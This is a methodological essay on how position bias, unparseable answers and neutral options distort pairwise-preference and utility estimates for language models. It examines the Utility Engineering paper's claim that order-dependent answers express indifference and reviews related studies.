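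*Improving the estimation of psychometric functions in 2AFC discrimination tasks* (2011) points out that this constraint applies only when the two stimuli differ in nothing but the quantity being judged. People see vertical lines as longer than horizontal ones. In a 1997 experiment that the paper re-examines, observers called the vertical line longer 88 to 96 percent of the time when the two were the same length, even with both orders pooled. The paper's generalisation still fits the two orders separately but estimates the point of equality from the data. Preference questions are closer to the case of the lines, because a kayak and a horse differ in almost every respect and no physical measurement can show in advance where their values are equal.

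A single bonus b may be too simple to describe order effects, at least in people. Hellström and Rammsayer, in an abstract in the same 2013 conference volume, had 28 people compare short intervals of sound or light. When the standard lasted one second, people tended to perceive the first interval as shorter than an identical one that followed. When it lasted a tenth of a second, the effect reversed. They argue that a simple habit of answering "first" or "second" cannot explain this. Order can change the steepness of the curve as well as its position. Dyjas and Bausenhart, in the same volume, report that observers usually discriminate better when the standard comes first, and note that Thurstonian difference models have trouble explaining this. If language models behave in similar ways, b will depend on the pair and s on the order, and neither will show in the average.

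A plateau in the middle of a pooled response curve could come from either position bias or guessing. The staircase derived above has one because it pools two steep curves that bias has shifted apart. *Stuck on a Plateau?* (2018), a study of how people judge which of two signals came first, discusses a model in which people need a minimum separation between the signals to perceive any order. Below that minimum they guess, which also flattens the middle of the curve.

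Separating the two orders helps, but only partly. *Does time ever fly or slow down?* (2014) shows, for judgements of duration, that when undecided observers guess with a bias, the curves for the two orders change shape as well as moving apart. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana simulated 2,000 observers, with 40 trials in each order at each of 11 test levels, and found that forced choices gave less accurate estimates than a format that allowed "undecided" as an answer. An observer who is never undecided but leans towards one position can produce almost the same forced choices as one who is often undecided and guesses with a bias. Comparing the two orders therefore shows how much position affects the choice, but can't distinguish between these two causes.

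### Half a vote for each option

Experimenters who collect undecided answers can still lose them when they score the data. Fechner suggested counting each one as half correct and half incorrect. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana describe a more recent experiment on visual contrast that used this rule to reduce three kinds of answer to two. They went back to the experiment's original answers and fitted all three kinds.

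*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, published in June 2026, applies similar scoring to language models. If the researchers' program cannot read an answer as a choice between the two options, each gets half a vote. Such an answer might be a refusal, a remark that both outcomes matter, or a formatting mistake, whereas Fechner's undecided observers meant to report that they could not tell.

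If a share q of the answers is unparseable and x wins a share m of the others, the recorded share for x is

$$(1-q)\,m + \frac{q}{2}$$

With m = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the recorded share for x is 0.82, and the ratio of utility gap to noise that the fit infers from this pair falls from 1.28 to 0.92. At this q, the recorded share cannot exceed 0.9, however strongly the model favours x when it answers. Position bias can have exactly the same effect. If a model picked the first option regardless of content in a fifth of its answers, the order-averaged share would follow the same formula, with the same q.

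The study's other settings make the resemblance closer. It elicited preferences at temperature 0, which makes a model give its most likely answer every time. (The paper describes this as matching the protocol of *Utility Engineering*, but Mazeika and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for most of their experiments.) With one fixed answer in each order, the possible results for a pair are few:

| Answers in the two orders | Recorded share for x |
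|---|---|
| x in both | 1 |
| x in one, unparseable in the other | 0.75 |
| x in one, y in the other | 0.5 |
| Unparseable in both | 0.5 |
| y in one, unparseable in the other | 0.25 |
| y in both | 0 |

A model that chose x once and refused once gets 0.75, which looks like a moderate preference. A model that refused twice gets 0.5, the same as one that picked the first option twice. How much this affected the study's utilities depends on how many answers were unparseable and which questions produced them. If they were spread evenly, they would compress every share toward 0.5 in the same proportion. Refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly, since a model has more reason to refuse questions about whose life to save than questions about agricultural research.

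Discarding the unparseable answers would create a different error, because a model that usually refuses would look as decided as one that always answers. Ulrich and Vorberg's programs handle a related problem, lapses of attention, by estimating their frequency separately. A utility model could do the same for unparseable answers if the experimenter first recorded them as a third category.

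## The argument that order-dependent answers express indifference

Soon after *Utility Engineering* appeared in February 2025, readers tried its questions. A thread on the social network X gave several cases in which the order of the options affected the answer more than their content did. Another reader gave GPT-4o-mini a few harmless comparisons and found that it generally picked "A", regardless of which option had that label.

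Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders from the start, and in a revised version of the paper they added Appendix G, "Order Effects: A Learned Strategy to Represent Indifference", to explain why. They argue that a model that always picks "A" is expressing indifference in the only way a forced choice allows. If they are right, 0.5 is the correct score for an order-dependent pair, and scoring the two orders separately would add no information. Nostalgebraist, who disputed much else in the paper, found this part of the defence sensible.

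### The argument, premise by premise

The appendix's reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. A forced choice leaves no way to answer "equal", so a model without a preference needs some rule for answering. It could alternate at random or always give the same letter as a placeholder.
2. Real models use a placeholder. On pairs where GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no clear favourite, it tends to repeat one letter in both orders.
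3. Averaging turns a repeated letter into 0.5, which is how a Thurstonian model represents indifference.
4. Utilities fitted to the averaged answers predict held-out choices better than utilities fitted without averaging, which suggests that 0.5 was the right way to read the repeated letters.

The first premise is true of people as well as models, and the third is arithmetic. The second and fourth rest on experiments. For the argument to hold, those experiments must show both that a model picks the same letter in both orders and why it does so.

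No experiment supports the word "learned" in the title. Mazeika and colleagues tested chat models and did not compare them with the same models at earlier stages of training. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* did test base models, and the small ones often put most of their probability on "A" whatever the question. A model can therefore be biased towards "A" before it has learned to answer users' questions. Later training might still turn that bias into a way of handling ties, but nobody has shown that it does.

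### A car or $3,000

The appendix's most intuitive evidence is a choice between a car and a sum of money. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the sum was $3,000. It took the money in both orders when Mazeika and colleagues raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. They conclude that the model has meaningful preferences and expresses its indifference at $3,000 by answering "A".

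The example shows that GPT-4o takes the content of the options into account, because a model that ignored it would have answered "A" all six times. But at least three explanations fit all six answers.

The first is exact indifference. The car is worth exactly $3,000 to the model, and the model breaks the tie by answering "A". This requires some luck, because the round number the experimenters chose would have had to match the car's value to the model exactly.

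Answers can also depend on order because a position bonus overrides a weak preference. Suppose the model values the car at $4,000 and counts whichever option comes first at double its value. If $3,000 is listed first, it counts as $6,000, so the model picks the money. If the car is listed first, it counts as $8,000, so the model picks the car. The model picks the first option both times, although it values the car at $1,000 more than the money. The answer depends on the order for any sum between $2,000 and $8,000. Below that range the model always picks the car, and above it the model always picks the money.

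The third is a preferential gap. The model prefers the car to any sum under $2,000 and prefers any sum over $8,000 to the car, but it does not rank the car against the sums in between. When it is asked to choose anyway, it answers "A" by default.

Whether the first explanation or one of the other two is right matters for the paper's claims. If "always A" reflects a preferential gap, the model's preferences are incomplete and no utility function represents them in the strict sense. Mazeika and colleagues say in their background section that any agent could have preferential gaps, but they do not consider them in the appendix.

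The appendix is also in tension with the paper's evidence for completeness. Mazeika and colleagues use a model's average confidence, meaning how far its order-averaged choices lie from 50–50, as a proxy for completeness. Larger models are more confident, and the paper takes this as a sign that their preferences are becoming more complete. But an agent can be indifferent about many pairs and still have complete preferences. If low confidence means indifference, as Mazeika and colleagues argue in the appendix, then rising confidence shows only that the model has fewer ties. It would show growing completeness if the model lacked preferences about the low-confidence pairs. Confidence also rises when a model answers differently framed questions consistently, which is desirable on either reading. However, the paper can't consistently treat choosing the same letter in both orders as a tie in the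 appendix and as a missing preference in its evidence for completeness.

### Why order effects cluster in low-confidence pairs

For the second premise, Mazeika and colleagues plotted how often two models chose each letter on five randomly sampled pairs with a confidence below 70 percent. GPT-4o often leaned toward "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly toward "B". Averaged over low-confidence pairs, each model favored the same letter as it did in the sample. Mazeika and colleagues infer that order effects arise where the model has no strong preference.

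Part of this result follows from the definition of confidence, which is calculated after averaging. If the more likely choice in a pair changes with the order, the average must lie between 0.25 and 0.75, so the confidence is at most 75 percent, whatever the reason for the change. If a model had firm preferences and an even stronger pull towards "A", its order effects would also appear in the low-confidence group, because the pull lowers the confidence.

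A pair can also have low confidence because the model answers at random in both orders, but the plots show that these models often leaned toward one letter instead. The lean was in the same direction from pair to pair, which counts against the idea that each pair has its own quirk of wording favouring one order. It does not show which of the three explanations is right, since a placeholder, a constant bonus and a fallback for gaps would all favour the same letter throughout.

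Better evidence that order effects occur in close calls would require a measure of closeness that order can't affect. *Utility Engineering* has no such measure, but work on language models as judges gives some support to the same conclusion. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a 2024 study by Shi and colleagues for the finding that position bias in judges is strongest when two responses are close in quality. This makes it unlikely that position often overrides strong preferences. However, a small difference in quality is still a difference, and a position bonus affects those pairs most.

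### Why averaging improves the fit

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to the answers of a wide range of models, with and without averaging over the two orders, and compared the held-out accuracy. They report that averaging improved accuracy markedly, and they regard this as strong evidence that order-dependent answers express indifference. They present the results as a scatter plot with axes running from 0.5 to 0.9, but give no numbers for individual models.

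This kind of improvement is to be expected, because a Thurstonian model has no term for position. Suppose that content decides 70 of 100 held-out pairs and position decides the other 30, and that the experimenter asks about each pair in one randomly chosen order. A perfect ranking of the outcomes will predict all of the 70 and about half of the 30, for an accuracy of about 85 percent. In the data used for fitting, likewise, nearly a third of the answers carry no information about the outcomes and add random error to the fitted utilities. Asking in both orders and averaging the answers cancels the effect of position.

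Averaging would improve the fit by the same amount whatever the reason position decides those 30 pairs. For example, the improvement would be the same if a software fault recorded "A" for them regardless of the model's answer, but the fault would not represent indifference.

If anything, a weak preference with a position bonus predicts a larger improvement than exact indifference does. In the earlier example, with a utility gap of 0.5, noise of 0.5 and a position bonus of 1, ten answers in a single order will nearly always favour the option listed first. Pooling ten answers from each order gives the better option a majority about 82 percent of the time, and nearly all the remaining cases are ties. Averaging recovers a weak preference that a single order hides, so a good ranking's prediction of that preference is counted as correct. With exact indifference there is no preference to recover,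 so any real improvement has to come from the other pairs. Mazeika and colleagues could check this with their existing data by reporting the improvement separately for the order-dependent pairs.

Mazeika and colleagues may also have scored the averaged and unaveraged fits against different answers. Neither version of the appendix specifies which held-out answers they used for the unaveraged fits. If they used the same answers for both, the higher accuracy means that averaging produced better utilities. If they scored each kind of fit against its own answers, part of the improvement could come from an easier test. In the example with 100 pairs, the perfect ranking scores 85 percent against answers from a single order. Averaging turns the 30 pairs that position decides into ties. The same ranking would then score 100 percent if the scorer left out ties, but about 85 percent if the scorer assigned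 each tie to an option arbitrarily.

Ties matter here because Mazeika and colleagues turn each held-out choice share into a hard label (one winner per pair) before calculating accuracy. They do not explain how they label a pair that splits 50–50.

Averaging works better than ignoring position, but that alone can't show that order-dependent answers are ties. A more demanding comparison would add a third fit, to the unaveraged answers, with an explicit position term like the one Cai and colleagues estimate for each judge.

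### Tests that would separate the explanations

Philosophers have a standard test for telling indifference from a preferential gap, which is to sweeten one option slightly. If the car and $3,000 are exactly equal in value, $3,100 is better than the car, and GPT-4o should take the money in both orders. If a position bonus or a gap covers every sum from $2,000 to $8,000, the extra $100 changes nothing and the model still answers "A". The following table adds this test to the three comparisons in the appendix, using the invented figures from above:

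| Comparison | Exact indifference | Weak preference and position bonus | Preferential gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 or the car | Car in both orders | Car in both orders | Car in both orders |
| $3,000 or the car | "A" in both orders | "A" in both orders | "A" in both orders |
| $10,000 or the car | Money in both orders | Money in both orders | Money in both orders |
| $3,100 or the car | Money in both orders | "A" in both orders | "A" in both orders |
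| $3,000 or the car, with a weaker pull towards "A" | No choice based on content | Car in both orders | No choice based on content |

The appendix reports only the first three rows, where the columns agree. The sweetening test works only if the model treats $3,100 as better than $3,000, so as a control, an experimenter would have to ask it to choose between the two sums directly, in both orders. It would also help to try sweeteners of several sizes, because if a model's answers are noisy, an extra $100 might shift its choice probability too little to detect in ten answers.

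Sweetening is a special case of a more general test, which checks whether ties are transitive. Exact indifference is transitive, so if the car is exactly as good as $3,000 and a kayak is exactly as good as the car, the kayak is exactly as good as $3,000. Ties that come from a position bonus are not transitive. In the earlier example of the kayak, the horse and the parrot, position decides both comparisons with the horse, yet the kayak beats the parrot in both orders.

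The psychologist R. Duncan Luce described preferences with this structure in 1956 and called them a semiorder. His example was a row of cups of coffee, each with a tiny bit more sugar than the last. A drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and has no preference between them, but may strongly prefer the first cup to the last. In a semiorder, an agent prefers x to y exactly when

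$$U(x) > U(y) + b$$

for some fixed threshold b. A model without noise that adds a constant bonus b to the first option picks x in both orders under exactly this condition. Its both-order agreement is therefore a semiorder, with the position bonus in the role of Luce's threshold for taste.

If a model's answers often contain triples like the kayak, the horse and the parrot, its order-dependent pairs can't all be exact ties. But preferential gaps produce such triples too. For example, a model might have no preference between the car and either $3,000 or $3,100, yet clearly prefer $3,100 to $3,000.

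A chain of sweeteners can sometimes distinguish a gap from a constant bonus. Suppose that GPT-4o prefers $3,100 to $3,000, and $3,200 to $3,100, in both orders. If there is only a constant bonus b, each step must add more than b in utility, so the utilities of the three sums span more than 2b. But if all three sums' comparisons with the car depend on the order, each sum's utility must lie within b of the car's, so the three can span at most 2b. A constant bonus therefore can't explain this set of answers.

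That result would not rule out preferential gaps or position bonuses that vary between pairs. Position may affect a model's choice more when the options are unlike, such as money and a car, than when both are sums of money. To rule out a varying bonus, an experimenter has to change the bonus itself.

One way to reduce the first option's advantage is to replace "A" and "B" with labels that influence the model's choice less. Offering two identical options, such as a car or a car, shows how strong that influence is, since content can't decide the answer. Suppose new labels made the first option count for 1.25 times its value instead of double. If the model values the car at $4,000, the range of sums for which its answer depends on the order would shrink from $2,000–$8,000 to $3,200–$5,000, and it would now choose the car over $3,000 in both orders.

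If the model is indifferent or has a gap in its preferences, new labels may lead it to switch to another label or pick at random, but they don't change the sums on which it has no stable preference. The experimenter should therefore track the range of sums over which neither option wins in both orders, and not just the size of the position effect, which could shrink under all three explanations. Clear comparisons, such as the one between $10,000 and the car, would show whether the new labels have altered the model's preferences. Researchers have since begun to study ties and distorted preferences experimentally.

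Asking the model to explain itself is less useful. GPT-4o-mini's reasons for answering "B" in both orders of the $30 question never mentioned being indifferent. This would count against the appendix's view if the explanations were reliable, but Mazeika has observed, from only a few examples, that models tend to rationalise a choice afterwards, including when their choices split evenly. If he is right, a model's explanation isn't evidence for or against indifference.

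### Is near-indifference enough?

The best reply open to Mazeika and colleagues is that GPT-4o might slightly prefer the car rather than be exactly indifferent, but that a difference small enough for list position to override hardly matters. In a paragraph added to the NeurIPS version, they argue similarly that order effects do not by themselves make preferences unsuitable for utility modelling, and that only the accuracy of the fit matters once averaging has removed those effects. The fit is accurate for GPT-4o, whose fitted utilities predict 92.0 percent of held-out choices, compared with 50.3 percent for a simulated model that answers at random.

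The paper's other figures for GPT-4o also support the reply. The model's average confidence is 90.3 percent. When position completely decides a pair, the confidence is 50 percent, so position could completely decide at most 19 percent of the pairs, even if the model were fully certain about the rest. A comparison with a third outcome can also reveal a small difference that the direct comparison hides, as the kayak and the parrot did for the horse. So near-indifference is probably enough for the claim that GPT-4o has a broadly consistent ranking.

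The differences may not always be small. The answers in the appendix place the lower end of the order-dependent range between $1,000 and $3,000 and the upper end between $3,000 and $10,000. The range could therefore be a few dollars wide, or its top could be nearly ten times its bottom. A tenfold difference is about the size of the exchange rates between lives that made the paper famous. Anyone who wants to call such pairs nearly equal first has to measure the range, which they could do by testing a few more sums.

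A measured preference can depend heavily on whether order-dependent answers are counted as indifference. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Llama 3.1 70B compared product descriptions, and position decided 72 percent of the items that involved its own descriptions but only 26 percent of those that involved other models' descriptions. It chose its own text 63 percent of the time over all items, and 83 percent of the time on items where both orders agreed.

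If the items decided by position are ties, the lower figure is a fair summary, and Llama favours its own writing less than it favours other models' writing, by 0.195. If position masked real preferences, the items decided by content may be the better guide, and on those the difference is only 0.019, in the other direction. The same answers support either conclusion, and the higher figure could still be wrong, because the items decided by position may be the ones on which Llama's preferences were weaker or ran the other way.

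Preferential gaps are a harder problem for the reply, because they can be large. Someone torn between two careers does not regard them as nearly equal, and may stay torn even if the salary for one rises a lot. A model with large gaps could still produce accurate fits if enough of its other comparisons were clear. High accuracy after averaging is therefore compatible with incomplete preferences, so it can't be the only test of whether a utility function can represent them.

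The reply also changes what indifference means. In the paper's Thurstonian model, the utilities drawn for two outcomes are practically never equal, so an agent that chose the higher draw would have no ties to break. If two outcomes had equal means, it would pick each half the time in either order instead of always choosing the same letter. To get "always A" from near-indifference, the defender has to add a threshold below which the agent ignores differences and uses its placeholder. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana's undecided observers have a threshold of this kind.

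With a constant threshold, the agent's preferences form what Luce called a semiorder. Semiorders have a good deal of structure, so it would be odd to call the agent's choices incoherent. But its utilities do not meet the definition in *Utility Engineering*, because the agent can be indifferent between two outcomes whose utilities differ.

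## Experiments that separate ties from distorted or missing preferences

GPT-4o's answers about the car fit exact indifference, a weak preference that position overrides, and a preferential gap equally well. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations in two ways. Some repeat one close comparison hundreds of times to see whether the model favours an option once the effect of position cancels out. Others add an answer such as "no preference" to see whether the model chooses it.

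### Wall colours and résumés

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) took the first approach in *Fragile Preferences*. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to pick a wall colour for a child's room, or the stronger of two job candidates. The colours came in four tiers of quality, from Ideal (aqua, sky blue) through Fair and Plain to Harsh (onyx, burgundy). The résumés covered four professions and ran from Best to Weak. Each comparison used options from the same tier and was run in both orders. The colours weren't labelled with letters or numbers, and the models answered with the name of a colour, so any position effect there comes from a colour's place in the list.

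The experiment compares temperature 0, at which a model nearly always gives its most likely answer, with temperature 1, at which it samples answers according to their probabilities. At temperature 1, a most likely answer with a probability of 0.55 appears 55 percent of the time instead of nearly always.

Yin and colleagues classify a pair by the order-averaged probability of choosing x at each temperature:

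| Verdict | Average at temperature 0 | Average at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference for x | About 1 | Above 0.5 |
| Fragile preference for x | About 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| Indifference | About 0.5 | 0.5 |

In an example of a fragile preference, two options are worth 5 and 5.1, and coming first adds 0.2. Without noise, whichever option comes first wins. If a random amount between -0.4 and 0.4 is added to the first option's value, the better option wins 87.5 percent of the time when it comes first and 37.5 percent when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, it wins 62.5 percent of the time, so the preference that was invisible at temperature 0 shows up at temperature 1.

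At temperature 0, all twelve colour comparisons (three models, four tiers) were order-dependent. Each model picked the same position at least 98 percent of the time. These results can't show how common order-dependent pairs are, because Yin and colleagues selected pairs in which neither colour consistently won.

They then collected 600 answers for each pair at temperature 1. Eight of the twelve pairs showed a statistically significant preference, three with p-values below one in a million. Claude 3 Haiku chose pale linen over oyster in 64 percent of its answers and, for a child's room, black over hot pink in 61 percent. Llama 3 8B chose hot pink over burgundy in 65 percent. Five of twelve résumé pairs also gave a significant result, with the largest split at 66–34.

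The count of eight is somewhat high because the reported percentages and p-values for the colours fit one-sided tests, whereas those for the résumés fit two-sided ones. Two-sided tests would leave seven significant colour pairs, and a standard correction for running twelve tests would leave only the three strongest. Those three still show that an order-dependent pair need not be an exact tie.

Most of the other significant leanings were slight, at 54 to 56 percent. But these figures average probabilities, which understates a preference when position has a strong effect. In its first 100 answers about pale linen and oyster, Claude 3 Haiku picked the second colour listed 80 percent of the time. Together with the 64 percent average for pale linen, this implies that the model chose pale linen about 34 percent of the time when that colour came first and 94 percent when it came second. Averaging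 the log-odds of these two rates instead gives 74 percent.

With 20 answers per pair, as in *Utility Engineering*, the standard error of a share is about 11 percentage points, compared with 2 points for 600 answers. A 56 percent leaning would be indistinguishable from a tie based on that pair's answers alone, though comparisons with other outcomes could still reveal it.

A preference for "black" might also be a preference for the word rather than the colour. Claude 3 Haiku similarly favoured a name, choosing "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons in which the two names appeared equally often with each résumé. In the 600-answer résumé test, Yin and colleagues controlled for this by using two names that the models treated about equally and attaching each to both résumés. They could not do the same with colours, because a colour option consists only of its name.

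### The average inside the test

Yin and colleagues warn that averaging often gives all the options equal scores when position bias is strong. Their own test also relies on an order-averaged frequency, but this does little harm to its positive results. If position adds a constant bonus, the average stays on the correct side of 0.5, so a reliable departure from 0.5 means something about the options affects the choice.

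The conclusion that a model is indifferent is much less secure. GPT-4o-mini picked the first of two Best résumés 100 percent of the time even at temperature 1, and Claude 3 Haiku picked the second of two Weak résumés 100 percent of the time. Averaging over both orders therefore gave 50–50 in each case. The definitions count this as indifference, but a model with a clear preference would give the same result if its position bonus were large enough compared with the noise. Yin and colleagues accept that an average of 0.5 at temperature 1 does not establish the cause of the order effect.

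Averaging can also hide a preference that the data contain. GPT-4o-mini split 53–47 between two Ideal colours, which the study counts as compatible with chance (p = 0.118). The calculation treats the 600 answers as coin tosses, so the count for either colour would typically differ from 300 by about 12. But in the first 100 answers, GPT-4o-mini picked the colour listed first 98 percent of the time. If it did roughly the same throughout, chance would typically change the count by only three or four, and the observed excess of about 15 would be strong evidence of a preference. A test that compared the two orders directly would account for this smaller variation.

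Yin and colleagues also have no category for preferential gaps. A model that had a gap and chose by position would average 0.5 at both temperatures and be counted as indifferent. Detecting the gap would require slightly improving one of the options, which they did not do.

### First among good options, second among poor ones

The study's most surprising result is that the models tended to pick the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. The table gives the percentage of answers at temperature 1 that went to the first option. It includes Claude 4 Sonnet, a larger and newer model on which Yin and colleagues repeated the colour comparisons.

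| Model and task | Top tier | Second tier | Third tier | Bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, colours | 98 | 89 | 31 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, colours | 73 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Llama 3 8B, colours | 72 | 86 | 60 | 16 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, colours | 91 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, résumés | 100 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 63 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 82 | 83 | 8 | 0 |

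If GPT-4o-mini has a placeholder of the kind that Mazeika and colleagues describe, it changes with the options. It is "first" for two pale blues and "second" for two blacks. When choosing among three colours, GPT-4o-mini mostly picked the first of the Ideal colours and the last of the Harsh ones, and at temperature 0 it always picked the middle one of the Plain colours.

This does not refute the argument for averaging, which only requires a model to choose the same position in both orders of a pair. A person might also break ties differently depending on the options, taking the first of two good meals but the second of two bad ones in the hope that it is better. But it is hard to treat the choice of position as a fixed signal of "no preference", because it carries information about the options. Yin and colleagues even suggest treating a strong lean towards the first option as a hint that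 both are good.

A distorted comparison would explain the reversal more simply. Yin and colleagues speculate that models judge options against a baseline learned in training. Suppose, for illustration, a model also gives the first option 1.2 times its normal weight. If two good colours are worth 5 and 5.1 above the baseline, whichever comes first gains at least 1 and wins. If two poor colours are worth 5 and 5.1 below it, whichever comes first loses at least 1, so the second wins. In both cases the model has a slight preference, but the effect of position outweighs it. As Yin and colleagues acknowledge, a baseline does not obviously explain the preference for the middle of three colours.

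A reversal of this kind would also undermine utility models with a single position bonus, since the bonus would have to change sign between pairs. The outcomes in *Utility Engineering* range from windfalls to deaths, so Mazeika and colleagues could look for the reversal in their existing data. They would need to split the low-confidence pairs into those with good outcomes and those with bad ones, then check whether each model's favoured letter changes.

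Later studies also suggest that the bias depends on the question. Denney and DiGiuseppe asked a model to compare statements in two replications of political science research. Swapping the order changed the model's choice in 8.8 percent of cases in the first replication and 8.5 percent in the second, but the model leaned towards the second statement in the first replication and hardly leaned either way in the second. They conclude that the effect probably depends on the question rather than being a fixed trait of the model. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) offered 30 models a choice between a short-term and a long-term option at ten time horizons. In most model families, order bias peaked over a particular range of horizons, such as 20 to 50 years for the Claude models.

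That study holds that a model whose choice flips with the order is not expressing a preference at all, which is a stricter view than Mazeika's or Yin's. The wall-colour results suggest that it is too strict. Claude 3 Haiku's choice between pale linen and oyster flipped with the order at temperature 0, but the model clearly leaned towards pale linen at temperature 1.

### Newer models and better candidates

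The three main models in *Fragile Preferences* were small and have long been superseded. Yin and colleagues tested Claude 4 Sonnet for position effects but not for fragile preferences. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) provides newer evidence from four open-weight models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B.

They wrote a baseline résumé for each of 14 jobs, then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three desirable ones. One résumé in each pair was therefore stronger by design, so they did not have to guess which option the model really preferred. The 15 specialists they consulted agreed with the intended ranking 81 percent of the time on average. The models saw each pair in both orders and could name the stronger candidate or declare a tie.

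All four models picked the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second. Roy and colleagues report increases of 58 percent for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models picked it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues infer that the models were then more likely to pick the weaker one. This does not quite follow, because some of the remaining answers could have been ties.

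Even so, the result is some evidence against the claim that order effects express indifference when a question forbids it. These models could say "tie", and the order still affected their choices, even though the options differed in ways that ought to matter to anyone hiring. The experiment does not show what a model would do with two résumés it considers equal, and choosing the better-qualified candidate tests competence more than preference.

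When the models chose from four résumés, they favoured the last position both in the set with missing qualifications and in the set with extra ones, so the reversal between good and poor options did not appear in the same form. The résumés may not have varied enough in quality to produce a reversal, or newer models may behave differently.

### When a model may decline to choose

The simplest way to find out whether a model is indifferent might be to offer it a "No preference" option. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tried this with the 11 countries from the exchange-rate analysis in *Utility Engineering*. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving one person from each of two countries, using a five-point scale from "Strongly prefer Option A" to "Strongly prefer Option B", with "No preference" in the middle. They presented every pair in both orders, three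 times each, then repeated the experiment with a four-point scale that left out "No preference".

GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale but answered "No preference" every time on the five-point scale. Khan and colleagues conclude that the unequal valuations in *Utility Engineering* may result from the forced choice rather than a deeply held bias.

If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent and always gave the same answer on the four-point scale, such as "Somewhat prefer Option A", the two orders would cancel and every country would score 0.5. The scores were unequal even after averaging, so nationality had some influence when GPT-4o had to choose. Random variation might account for part of the inequality, since each ordered pair had only three answers.

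"No preference" is also the answer that most people would consider proper to the question of whose life is worth more. GPT-4o may have learned to give it even if its other choices would treat the two lives unequally. Khan and colleagues compared only one life with one life, but they could have sweetened one side by comparing one life in the first country with two in the second. A model that still answered "No preference" would have a preferential gap or a rule against making such comparisons.

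Adding a neutral answer sometimes makes much less difference. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added "Prefer not to answer" to tests of social bias that ask models to choose between groups. The models used it, but when they did choose, the balance between the options rarely moved by more than five percentage points. The study concludes that how often a model abstains is a poor guide to whether it is unbiased. Together with GPT-4o's unanimous neutrality, these results suggest that a neutral option can hide nearly all the evidence of a preference on one topic and almost none on another.

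Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority when they conflict, and let them answer "equal" or "it depends" instead of choosing. Depending on the model, these two answers made up between 48.2 and 100 percent of responses. In a second experiment, they asked the models to choose between actions in moral dilemmas. Some models, including versions of Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model, hardly ever committed to an action, while the Llama models usually did.

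The distinction between "equal" and "it depends" matters for utility models. "Equal" is a claim of indifference, while "it depends" could mean that the model has a preference gap or that it would have a definite preference if it knew more about the situation. Gemma-3-4B chose "equal" about 70 percent of the time, whereas Qwen-3-8B mostly chose "it depends", a difference that a forced choice hides.

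Mahajan and colleagues also found that the models' stated values predicted their behaviour better when the neutral answers were left out. They ranked 16 values by each model's direct answers and again by its forced choices in the dilemmas, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings (1 means identical, 0 unrelated). For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the direct questions allowed neutral answers. Forced answers about values that a model calls equal or conditional when allowed to seem to add more noise than information.

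When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. The second ranking was then based on very few firm choices, so the low correlation doesn't show that these models' values and actions conflict.

Position bias could also affect these neutral answers. Mahajan and colleagues always listed "equal" third and "it depends" fourth, and *To Compare, or Not to Compare* always put its neutral answer last. A model would therefore look undecided if it leans towards the last option and decisive if it leans towards the first. Varying the position of the neutral answer would separate this bias from actual indecision, but it would require testing many more orders.

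### Too many neutral answers, and too few

An experimenter who relies on a neutral option also needs to know whether models use it correctly. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models with pairs of résumés for which it was known whether one candidate was better qualified. In some pairs, one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications and more. In others, the two résumés described the same qualifications in different words and otherwise differed only in signs of the candidate's race or gender. The models could pick a candidate or abstain.

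GPT-4o-mini made both kinds of mistake. For software engineering jobs, it abstained on 20 percent of the pairs in which one candidate was better and picked a winner in 28 percent of the pairs in which they were equal. Llama 3.1 8B picked a winner in 82 percent of the equal pairs. GPT-5 abstained on 98 percent of the equal pairs and only 4 percent of the unequal ones. When the job was nursing, however, it abstained on just 84 percent of the equal pairs. For most of the nine models, the great majority of errors on unequal pairs were abstentions.

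A neutral answer from a strong model is reasonable evidence that it detects no relevant difference, at least between two similar résumés. On moral questions, models may give neutral answers too rarely. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) asked several models which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. The models rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose to flip a coin, while people facing the same decisions often did. Fine-tuning on a small number of examples brought the models closer to the human pattern, which suggests that the lack of neutral answers is partly a habit of answering.

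Preferential gaps may be even harder to report, because the model first has to recognise that nothing settles the comparison. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. Suppose someone ranks a kayak first, a horse second, a parrot third and a lamp fourth. The ranking does not determine whether they would rather have the kayak and the lamp or the horse and the parrot, because the first bundle contains both the best item and the worst.

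GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B almost never took this into account. They nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it held only that item and the other bundle had 20. They usually didn't mention that this choice rested on an assumption. When Hosseini and colleagues let the models write and run code, their programs made the same assumption and got every such comparison wrong.

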